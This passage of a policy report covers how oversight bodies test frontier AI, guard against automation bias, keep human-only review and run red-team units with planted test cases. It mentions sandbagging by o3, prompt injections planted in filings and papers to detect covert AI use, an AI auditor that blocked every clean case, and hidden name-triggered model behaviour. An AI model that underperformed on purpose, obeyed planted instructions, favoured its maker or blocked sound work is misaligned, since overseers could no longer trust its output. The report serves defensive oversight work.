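Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much more access than these public bodies had. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

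After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with a better language model could have studied the public version for months without learning this. This is the best recent evidence that an overseer's access may matter more than the strength of its tools.

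In November, METR followed this with a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

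That reason is plausible, and a government might have made the same decision. But the decision left METR unable to fully defend its finding in public. If another expert disputes the estimate, METR cannot cite its best evidence, and readers have to trust either METR or the company. A regulator in that position would have trouble defending its finding on appeal. It could ask a judge to read the withheld material in private, or have someone other than the developer decide what to redact. It could also agree on a publication date, since evidence that would help competitors today may be harmless in two years.

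### Ways to secure access

An overseer may want access to a frontier model to examine it or to use it as a tool. A regulator has to examine the model under review, which creates no conflict of interest, but using the same model to read the developer's filing does. Most of the remedies below let the overseer examine a model but don't provide a tool for daily work.

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to evaluate general-purpose models. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains what the Commission could demand under a draft regulation from March 2026. It could demand the weights, the computers that host the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. It could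 also order the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. This would stop the developer from learning what officials suspect, which most other designs don't prevent.

Uuk supports these powers but points out gaps in the draft, which sets no minimum length for an evaluation and doesn't require the Commission to publish even a summary of its findings. Uuk also wants evaluators to have access to versions of a model without its safeguards, because the safeguards can hide the model's capabilities. A right under EU law also doesn't bind the US government. If the US forbids what the EU requires, the developer has to break one law or the other, or withdraw from one market. The right wouldn't have given ENISA a tool for finding flaws in Europe's software either, because it covers the Commission's evaluations of models.

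Developers can agree to give an evaluator access before release, when its findings can still change the product. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. That is about half the time the three officials have. The framework may be less voluntary than it appears, because an official said that any future model exceeding Mythos's abilities would have to go through the government first, according to Fortune.

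Early access is often limited. Uuk says that outside evaluators can usually only send prompts and read answers. A stronger model of their own would help them write better prompts, but it wouldn't let them see inside the system. Uuk cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have underperformed on purpose without anyone noticing. An evaluator that relies on invitations may also hesitate to publish harsh findings.

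Few regulators could employ enough specialists to test frontier models, but several could rely on one institute that does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and the institute advertises "priority access to top models". The institute says that in 2026 it agreed to work with Australia's AI safety institute, and that the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. A bank supervisor could ask such an institute what a new model can do to a bank's software, without having the model itself. With an arrangement like this in April, the Fed could have got an independent answer within weeks.

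The drawback is that many regulators would depend on one body's judgement and repeat its mistakes. Disruption at that body would also affect them all. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that the director of CAISI in the United States resigned in July, three months after the administration picked him for the job. A regulator that had planned its reviews around CAISI's help could not have been sure that the work would continue.

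Officials can test a model on site when the developer will not let it leave the building. They bring their own test questions to a closed room, run them on an isolated copy of the model, inspect its internal workings, and take away only their notes and scores. This makes it hard for the developer to refuse on the grounds that someone might steal the weights. Before they leave, the officials should record a fingerprint of the model's files so they can later check that the developer released the model they tested.

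On-site testing is probably the best option for a regulator whose own AI is weak, because it gives deep access without permanent dependence. But the developer's staff run the machines and could see what the officials ask unless the law forbids it, and the officials need enough expertise to know what to look for in the few days they have. On-site testing also would not protect against an order like the one in June. That order's ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so ENISA's experts could not have avoided it by flying to San Francisco.

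## Human-only review and the ability to work without AI

The designs so far change which AI an oversight body uses, who runs it, or how much access the body gets. A body can also have people do some of its work without AI. The phrase "human review" can refer to three different arrangements:

- *Approval.* AI drafts a summary, recommendation or decision, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. This is usually what people mean by keeping a human in the loop.
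- *A human-only track.* The body draws a share of its cases at random, and officials decide them from start to finish without AI.
- *A manual reserve.* The body keeps enough trained staff, files and procedures to carry on its essential work if its AI fails or someone withdraws it.

An agency whose officials sign every AI draft has approval, but it could still employ nobody who has decided a case unaided in years.

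### Approving what AI has written

In the hypothetical safety filing case, an official signs a decision that a model drafted after leaving out page 412. The signature protects the regulator only if the official would notice the omission, and automation bias makes the official less likely to notice it.

The most precise measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts,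 but it provides little evidence of how often this happens at work.

Another study in the review is closer to the problem of page 412. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. Nothing on the screen was false, but the readers seem to have looked less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

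Training doesn't reliably prevent people from relying on faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

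People can also fail to notice that an AI tool is biased. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on hiring and lending decisions, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the same experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra work, as it would with a 600-page filing.

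There is also respectable evidence that people don't always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a task from their own job found a much weaker effect or none. In one trial covered by *Man and machine (2026)*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges followed a pretrial risk score only 70% of the time.

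AI can also make reviewers more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool for debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The tool checks each file against a list of legal requirements and highlights the passage behind each recommendation. Among 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. This works well when a statute lists what a file must contain, because the tool can flag a missing item, but it would help much less with a safeguard failure that nobody had thought to check for.

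Senior financial officials expressed doubts in 2026 about relying on human approval of AI actions. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop for everything AI agents do. In its June consultation on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries, listed the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at both institutions thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Industry participants raised similar doubts at roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarised and in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

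These doubts concern banks and insurers, and much of the worry is about speed, which isn't a problem for three officials with eight weeks to read one filing. But the FSB's remedy does apply to them. The FSB wants reviewers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and wants firms to investigate staff who approve everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who have responsibility without the power to prevent harm create an illusion of control.

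An oversight body could start by counting how often its officials change an AI draft. A rate near zero is a warning, but it could mean either that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, a study of pathologists, describes a better measure from earlier research, which counts the cases where a person had the right answer and gave it up for the machine's wrong one. To collect it, officials have to write down a provisional view before they open the AI's output. That habit is cheap, and probably worth adopting even if nobody analyses the data. (Planted test cases, which contain a known defect, can measure the same thing.)

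Having an official approve the AI's work leaves all five routes of dependence open. A careful official can catch some errors, but the supplier's model still determines what that official reads first.

### Legal rights to a human decision

Laws that give people a right to a human decision usually guarantee only that a human approves it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception for contracts or consent applies, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems.

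Courts and legislators have tried to stop organisations from meeting such duties by having someone sign off on decisions without really reviewing them. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025, but the new law still treats a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

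None of these laws entitles anyone to a decision made without AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered a similar option for its 2026 meeting, letting authors require that nobody use a language model to review their paper. A regulator could offer parties the same choice, provided it tells them that it uses AI. But it would have to keep those cases out of its random sample, because people who distrust AI, or who have a strong case and want a careful reading, would be the most likely to request human-only review.

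### Running a human-only track

A human-only track could work like this:

1. *Draw cases by lot.* The body draws from the full list of incoming cases before any software sorts or ranks them. Otherwise AI has already decided which cases people see. Officials can roll dice in public to start the draw, so nobody can steer an awkward case into or out of the track.
2. *Keep AI away from the reviewers.* They receive the original files, with no summaries, rankings or suggested questions. The rule has to say what counts as AI. ICML made an exception for web search and spelling checkers, where some use is hard to avoid.
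3. *Decide.* The reviewers record their decision, their reasons and the time they took. The parties receive this decision.
4. *Decide again with AI.* Different officials handle the same case in the usual way, without seeing the first result. Their decision has no legal effect.
5. *Compare the results.* The body looks at the outcome, the reasons and the evidence each team relied on. Two teams can reach the same decision although only one of them found page 412.
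6. *Investigate the differences.* A third person rereads the file without knowing which team used AI, and judges who was right. If the published decision was wrong, the body corrects it as it would any other.

The teams must not see each other's work because people also defer to other people. In an experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The fourth step also reveals the case to the AI supplier, so a regulator reviewing that supplier should take this step only after publishing the decision.

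Some institutions have already randomised access to AI to measure its effects. *Does AI help humans make better decisions? (2024)* describes a trial in a working court that randomised, case by case, whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) found hints in early trial data that a risk score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men rated as risky. A court would want to know about such a shift but could not detect it by reading cases one at a time. ICML randomly assigned some of its reviewers to its no-AI or AI-allowed rules so that it could compare their scores and correct for systematic differences.

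Decisions made without AI can also be wrong. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented judgment; in 10%, the award should have been smaller; and in 32%, the creditor should have had to fix errors before judgment.

Careful people also disagree with each other. The study's research assistants took about 14 minutes per case, and pairs of them agreed between 88% and 97% of the time on five of the seven requirements and every time on the other two. If disagreements on different requirements were independent, two assistants would disagree on at least one requirement in about a third of cases. An oversight body therefore needs to have two unaided teams decide some of the same cases, to learn how much difference is normal before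 it attributes differences to the AI.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the AI makes a certain kind of error in 1% of cases. The chance that *n* randomly drawn cases are all free of it is 0.99 to the power *n*, so reviewers need to draw 299 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If they notice only 60% of such errors, each case has a 0.6% chance of revealing one, and they need 498 cases for a 95% chance of finding an error.

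A large court could manage this easily. At 14 minutes each, reviewing 498 cases takes about 117 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. Including the AI-assisted decisions and the investigations would perhaps double or triple that. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year. The table shows what happens to smaller bodies that put 10% of their cases on the human-only track, assuming that reviewers notice every error.

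| Cases per year | Human-only cases | Chance of meeting the 1% error within a year | Time to reach 299 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3,000 | Almost certain | 5 weeks |
| 2,000 | 200 | 87% | 18 months |
| 200 | 20 | 18% | 15 years |
| 40 | 4 | 4% | 75 years |

By the time the smaller bodies had enough cases, their supplier would have replaced the model many times. A small caseload reduces the required sample a little. But if a regulator decides exactly 300 cases and three contain the error, it must still sample 189, nearly two-thirds of its work, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three.

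Finding a tilt takes even more cases, because no single decision has to be wrong. Suppose officials working alone rule for companies in 50% of cases, and officials using AI do so in 55%. The regulator compares two separate groups of cases. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

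The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 385 cases in each group, and detecting a shift from 50% to 70% takes about 90. A body with 200 cases a year could therefore detect only a shift of about 20 percentage points or more, and only by deciding about half of its cases without AI.

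Having both teams decide the same cases, as in the fourth step above, takes fewer decisions. Suppose the teams reach different outcomes in 15% of cases, with the AI-assisted outcome better for the company in 10% and worse in 5%. The net shift is again five points, but detecting it takes only about 470 cases, or 940 decisions, compared with 3,120 for two separate groups.

In the invented case, duplicating the review of even one filing would cost the AI regulator about $92,000, for three officials working eight weeks each at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for specialists. A cheaper option is to run its AI on filings that officials decided before they had the tool, preferably unpublished ones. It can also pool results with other regulators that use the same model for similar work. Ten regulators contributing 30 cases each would have 300, though they could still miss an error that depends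 on one regulator's own documents.

### What election officials do

Election officials have dealt with a similar problem for two decades, because they have to defend results from machines that losing candidates don't trust. In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST proposed a test called software independence. A voting system passes if people can detect any wrong result its software causes, even when they haven't noticed the fault or hack behind it.

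Paper ballots let officials check a machine count without relying on the machine. Voters mark or check a paper record, machines count it, and officials then draw ballots at random and read them by eye. In a risk-limiting audit, officials keep adding ballots to the sample until it strongly supports the reported winner or they have counted every ballot by hand. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

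Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published one such method in 2012. Suppose the machines report that Smith beat Jones by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with the number 1, multiply it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot for Smith, and multiply it by 0.9 for each ballot for Jones. They stop when the number reaches 20. If Smith had really tied or lost, the number would reach 20 no more than 5% of the time. If the reported result is accurate, the audit takes about 610 ballots on average, however many people voted. With a margin of 51% to 49%, it takes about 15,000.

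By the same test, an oversight body's decisions would be software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its AI could not cause an undetectable mistake. The body would need original records that its AI cannot alter, people able to judge them, and a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do when a sample of decisions contains too many errors. Most proposals for human review lack such a rule. A benefits agency, for example, could commit to redoing a whole month's decisions by hand if more than a set number of sampled ones are wrong. Without such a commitment, managers can explain away each discrepancy.

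The comparison works best for bodies with many similar cases. Every ballot counts equally, and a person can usually see whose name the voter marked. In a safety filing, one page may matter more than all the others. If officials drew 60 of the 600 pages at random and read them unaided, they would have a 10% chance of finding page 412. To get a 95% chance, they would have to read 570 pages. An AI regulator that wants this kind of assurance for a major filing should have someone read all of it. At 20 pages an hour, that takes 30 hours, which is feasible for the few decisions that matter most.

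### Covert AI use and evidence written by AI

A human-only track fails unnoticed if the reviewers use AI anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tested for this in 2026. The organisers hid text in each paper that a language model would read but a person would not see. The text was an instruction to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to use no AI, and checked every case by hand.

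Those reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference, so the share among reviewers under the no-AI rule was higher. The organisers assigned that rule only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept it. They say the method may catch only the most careless users, who paste a paper into a chatbot and copy the answer. An official with a backlog is at least as tempted to break such a rule and, in most offices, less likely to be caught.

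Covert use also makes a real tilt look smaller. If 20% of the supposedly unaided decisions come from officials who used AI, the five-point shift in the earlier example looks like four, and the regulator needs about 2,440 cases in each group instead of 1,560 to detect it. A regulator could hide instructions in its files to detect AI use, as ICML did, but only in working copies, since a hidden instruction in the official record would be hard to explain to a court. It would probably do better to give reviewers enough time and a computer without AI tools. Managers shouldn't compare these reviewers' speed with that of colleagues who use AI.

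Even a reviewer who follows every rule on human-only review may be reading AI-written material. If a developer's model drafted a 600-page filing, its order, emphasis and wording came from that model. AI can also increase the volume of material to review. Worledge and colleagues note that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases, which leaves less time for each one.

A paper record is of little use if nobody checks it. Some American voters, for example, choose candidates on a touchscreen that then prints their ballot. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Bernhard at the University of Michigan, the machines in a mock election changed one vote on every printout. Without special prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballot at all, and 6.6% reported the error to a poll worker. Witnesses who sign AI-drafted statements may check them no more carefully.

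Officials can examine the underlying evidence instead of relying on a written account of it. An AI regulator can ask for the raw test logs, an auditor can count the stock, and a court can have the witness answer questions in person. US judges have considered a draft rule, published in August 2025, that would hold machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony when no expert presents it. The rule would cover the output of an analysis program, but it would do little about a plausible statement that a chatbot wrote for a human witness.

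### Keeping a manual reserve

Keeping the ability to work without AI protects an oversight body against a different danger, losing access to the AI. This only works if staff still have the skills, so the body has to decide how often they should practise.

The best-known evidence on whether people lose skill when they work with AI comes from a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, which Sánchez reviews. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez warns that the study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or an existing trend could explain the fall. The study also doesn't show that any loss of skill lasts. But if the effect is real, it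 appeared within three months, so an annual exercise without AI would be too infrequent to prevent it.

Aviation regulators use a similar interval. Under US rules, a pilot must have handled the controls for three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in normal service. Practising hand-flying may not be enough, however. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do when an instrument failed.

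For an oversight body, the equivalent of that thinking is noticing what a filing leaves out and deciding what to ask next. Exercises should therefore include whole cases, not just easier tasks such as finding a quotation in a document. An official who decides 200 cases a year, 10% of them without AI, would do a full case unaided about every two and a half weeks. The AI regulator has too few filings for that, so each official could work through an old one every quarter and compare the result with the original decision.

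Staffing is the harder part. Suppose the Los Angeles court adopted the tool that Worledge and colleagues tested and cut its reviewers' hours by the 25.9% that the tool saved. If the tool then failed, the remaining staff could handle only 74% of the cases. At 30,000 cases a year, the backlog would grow by about 150 cases a week. The court could avoid this by keeping the hours and using the saved time for more careful review, but a finance ministry would have to accept that the tool saved no money.

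An exercise is the only convincing test of whether an oversight body can still work without AI. The body turns off its AI for a week without warning most of the staff, measures how many cases they finish, and notes which files they can't open and which steps nobody remembers. It then ranks its duties so that officials know which work can wait in a real outage.

Small oversight bodies could share backup capacity. Breeden asks whether banks need completely separate fail-over systems, or a way for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks arranged in 2022 under the Power Banking programme. Two audit offices could agree to cover each other's basic functions in the same way, if they arranged security clearances in advance and did not rely on the same AI supplier.

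Legislators can help at no cost by pausing a regulator's deadline while its AI is down. Otherwise, if filings are approved automatically when the regulator misses the deadline, a supplier of that AI whose own filing is under review would gain from an outage.

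## Red-team units that test the overseer's own AI

A week without AI shows whether an oversight body could cope with an outage, but officials may still be signing whatever the AI drafts during the rest of the year. Somebody has to insert mistakes into those drafts on purpose to learn how many of them officials miss in normal work.

A red-team unit tries to make the oversight body's AI-assisted process fail. It tests the whole process, from the model and its instructions to the official who signs. Its members sit outside the line of command of the officials they test, and they report to someone with the power to change the process, such as the head of the body or its board.

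Most AI red-teaming does not test the overseer's own AI. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, tests developers' models, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* presents this as an independent check on companies' claims. A regulator could do such testing very well and still not know whether its own officials would notice a problem that their AI missed.

### Testing the review of a filing

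The unit's main tool is the planted test case, a case with a known defect that goes into the normal workflow to see whether the reviewers catch it. For the AI regulator in the invented example, it could work like this:

1. The testers take a filing that the regulator closed some years ago and change the names and dates.
2. They write in several defects, such as a failed safeguard deep in an appendix, a percentage that contradicts its own table, or a hidden instruction telling the AI to call the safeguards adequate. They leave some filings clean.
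3. They give the list of defects to someone outside the unit, who keeps it sealed.
4. The filing arrives through the usual channel, and officials review it with their usual AI.
5. The testers stop the case before any decision takes effect, and compare what the officials found with the list.
6. For each miss, they use the logs to find out where it happened. The AI may have left the defect out, or it may have reported the defect and an official ignored it.

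The last step determines the remedy, since a better model won't help if officials skip what the current one reports.

*CrossAudit* (2026) describes a system in which one company's AI audits another's scientific work. An exploratory trial of the system had two problems that a regulator should avoid. A misconfigured file rule exposed the list of planted defects, so the developers had to withdraw their claim that the trial was sealed. An AI auditor also blocked all ten clean cases, although many of its objections were technically valid. Clean cases matter because an auditor that blocks everything will catch every planted defect.

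The testers can also submit the same material under different company names. Suppose they have the AI rate the seriousness of the problems in 40 passages twice, once with the passages attributed to company A and once to company B. The ratings differ on 12 passages, and on 10 of those the AI rates the problem as less serious under A's name. If the name made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. This test can expose a model that favours its maker, or a hidden behaviour triggered by one company's name, if the testers try the right name. It works less well if the AI can identify the developer from the technical details.

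The unit should rerun its old test cases whenever the model changes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises scoring every version by the same criteria, keeping questions or answers private, and checking a sample of automated scores against human judgement. With a hosted model, the supplier sees every test case the unit runs, so the unit regularly needs new ones.

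Finally, the testers can compare AI summaries with the originals. Two people read a section unaided, list the facts a decision-maker would need, and check which of them appear in the summary. They also look for statements in the summary that the section doesn't support. Unlike the random human-only track, this doesn't require anyone to decide the case again, so a small body can do it every month.

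### How much 20 planted defects can show

Suppose the unit plants 20 defects and the reviewers catch 14. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If the true rate were 46%, the reviewers would catch 14 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, they would catch 14 or fewer about as rarely. The regulator therefore can't tell whether its reviewers miss one defect in eight or more than half.

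Catching 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%. Catching 20 out of 20 would still be compatible with a true rate of 83%.

These intervals assume that each defect is a separate test. If the unit puts four defects in one filing and a tired official misses them all, that is closer to one failure than to four. Liu and Yang (2026) had this problem in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, where an AI auditor examined each of 24 flawed models three times. The three runs on a model always agreed, so the researchers based their interval on 24 results instead of 72.

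To compare two versions of a model, the unit can run both on the same cases. Suppose the new version misses some defects that the old one caught, and catches none that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, and six would about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the unit would need six such misses before it could say that the update had made a difference.

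The red-team unit should also count false alarms. Suppose 1% of the passages in real filings contain a serious defect, and reviewers catch 70% of these but also flag 10% of the sound passages. In 1,000 passages they would flag 7 real defects and 99 sound passages, so only about one flag in 15 would be worth pursuing. Officials who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the flags.

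This arithmetic doesn't help if the planted defects are easier to spot than real ones. A unit whose managers want a good score will be tempted to plant easy ones.

### The aviation regulator's red team

In the 1990s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran both easy and hard tests of baggage screening. According to the Office of Special Counsel (2003), the federal agency that handles whistleblower disclosures, local FAA staff put simulated bombs in uncluttered bags, where X-ray operators could readily see them. They followed rules meant partly to be fair to the airlines. During the same period, an FAA red team of about four to eight people, set up after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, hid the devices in cluttered bags as a terrorist might.

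Bogdan Dzakovic, who had led some of the team's missions, told the commission on the September 2001 attacks that where a local office reported a 90% detection rate for test objects at an airport, the red team found a rate of about 10% (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003).

In 1996 the FAA's red team planned 60 tests of baggage screening in Frankfurt. Screeners missed the first 13 devices. The FAA paused the tests to let the airlines improve, but when the tests resumed, screeners missed the next 18 devices, and the FAA ended the project. FAA inspectors then trained screeners with X-ray pictures of the bags they had missed, but nobody told the red team.

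The transport department's inspector general found that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. FAA headquarters did not track whether anybody fixed the problems, and it did not routinely share its letters to airlines with the local offices that were supposed to follow up. Dzakovic alleged that managers had deliberately suppressed the findings to protect the airlines. The inspector general did not find deliberate suppression, but did find gross mismanagement. If nobody suppressed the findings, the case is more worrying for anyone designing such a unit, because it means a team can do its job for a decade while the office receiving its reports has no procedure for acting on them.

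The evidence on advance notice is mixed. In August 1999 the team's manager told testers to contact local FAA officials before testing explosives-detection machines, to avoid wasted trips to broken ones. Dzakovic says that the first two airports tested this way scored 100%. The inspector general found that, across all the tests, the failure rate rose slightly after the change, though some testers had ignored the instruction. An oversight body should still keep its tests unannounced, because a good score is unreliable if officials knew the test was coming.

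After September 2001 the government disbanded the team. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) kept all the team's former members out of covert testing, although the investigation had blamed managers, not testers. Dzakovic, who filed a retaliation complaint, told the commission that the work for most of 2002 was mainly punching holes in paper and assembling binders. People considering a red-team unit will think about what happens to them afterwards, so the oversight body could give testers fixed terms, guarantee them an equivalent post when they leave, and let them report to a legislature if their own managers won't listen.

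The FAA also developed software that puts images of weapons onto the screens of working X-ray machines, to train screeners and keep them alert. A regulator could occasionally insert a known error into an AI summary and tell the official about it immediately afterwards. This would produce far more data than planted filings, at little cost. But staff may learn what the inserted errors look like, and the inspector general noted that the FAA never intended the software to replace covert tests that use realistic objects.

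### What happens after a bad result

In 2015, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Seventy tests were enough to establish a high failure rate, since the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 88%.

*Statement of John Roth* (Roth, 2015), the inspector general's testimony to Congress, explains that auditors without any special knowledge or training ran the 2015 TSA tests at eight airports. In 2013, the TSA's head had defended the agency by calling red-team members "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit, but that defence did not fit these auditors. A unit that tests AI should likewise use some ordinary staff, so that managers can't blame a bad result on the testers' expertise.

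Roth says that within 24 hours of receiving preliminary results, the homeland security secretary summoned the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the failures. The department also reassigned the agency's acting head, Fortune (2015) reported. When investigators tested the screeners again in 2017, the reported failure rate was still around 80%, according to *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* (Smith, 2017). In 2019 the inspector general's office told Congress that four rounds of covert tests since 2014 had continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems" (*Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019)).

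GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that the TSA created a process in 2015 for fixing system-wide weaknesses. The TSA's own testers submitted nine weaknesses, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them. Officials sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. GAO (2008) had already warned that the TSA had limited ability to use covert test results.

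The TSA then adopted the kind of rule that a red-team unit needs from the start. Within 60 days of a report, an executive committee must name an owner for the problem and set out a plan. The agency reviews progress every quarter and refers missed deadlines to its top leaders. An AI regulator could also require reviewers who fail a retest to stop using AI for that task until they pass.

The TSA's tests had also become routine. Some testers kept returning to the same airports, where screeners might recognise them, according to GAO (2019). The agency's inspection office later began choosing airports at random and barred testers from returning to one too soon. The TSA also concluded that test results from officials at the airports were not reliable enough for national analysis.

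Publishing test results puts pressure on managers to fix problems, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. GAO has repeatedly applied for subsidised health insurance under invented identities. Its *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the federal insurance marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024, and that 18 of 20 for 2025 still had cover that September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. GAO had already published similar results from tests covering 2014 to 2016. It warns that its applicants do not represent all applicants, so the 18 of 20 is not an estimate of how much fraud succeeds.

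The department classified the airport results, and the public learned of the 67-out-of-70 result from a leak. An AI regulator has less reason for secrecy. It could publish its catch rate, the date of each test and whether it has fixed the problem, and keep only the planted defects secret. A public-interest group could then quote a 70% catch rate when it appeals against an approval. A regulator that expects this may prefer not to test, so the law should require testing.

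### How banks hire their testers

Financial regulators have dealt with the risk that testers go easy on their own employer. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, specialists study how real attackers would target a particular bank, and testers try those attacks on its live systems. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test. Afterwards, the bank agrees on a repair plan, and its supervisors follow it up.

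The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally every three years. The detailed rules require an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. A firm may use its own staff as testers if the authority approves and is satisfied that they have no conflict of interest, but it must use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers.

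This rotation would suit an oversight body. Its own testers know which mistakes would do the most damage, while outside testers can report mistakes without embarrassing colleagues. But outside testers want to be hired again, so the board, rather than the managers whose process is being tested, should choose them. They also should not work for the AI supplier. DORA's testing rules apply to financial firms but not to their supervisors, so a supervisor can require a bank to undergo these tests without ever running one on itself.

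Testing every three years is too infrequent for AI, because a supplier may replace its model several times in that period. An oversight body could run a full covert test every year and repeat its old test cases after each model update.

### Finding a planted flaw inside a model

Planted cases test how a process handles documents. Researchers have also planted flaws in models to see whether auditors can find them. A red-team unit would need the same auditing skill to check a downloaded model for hidden behaviour.

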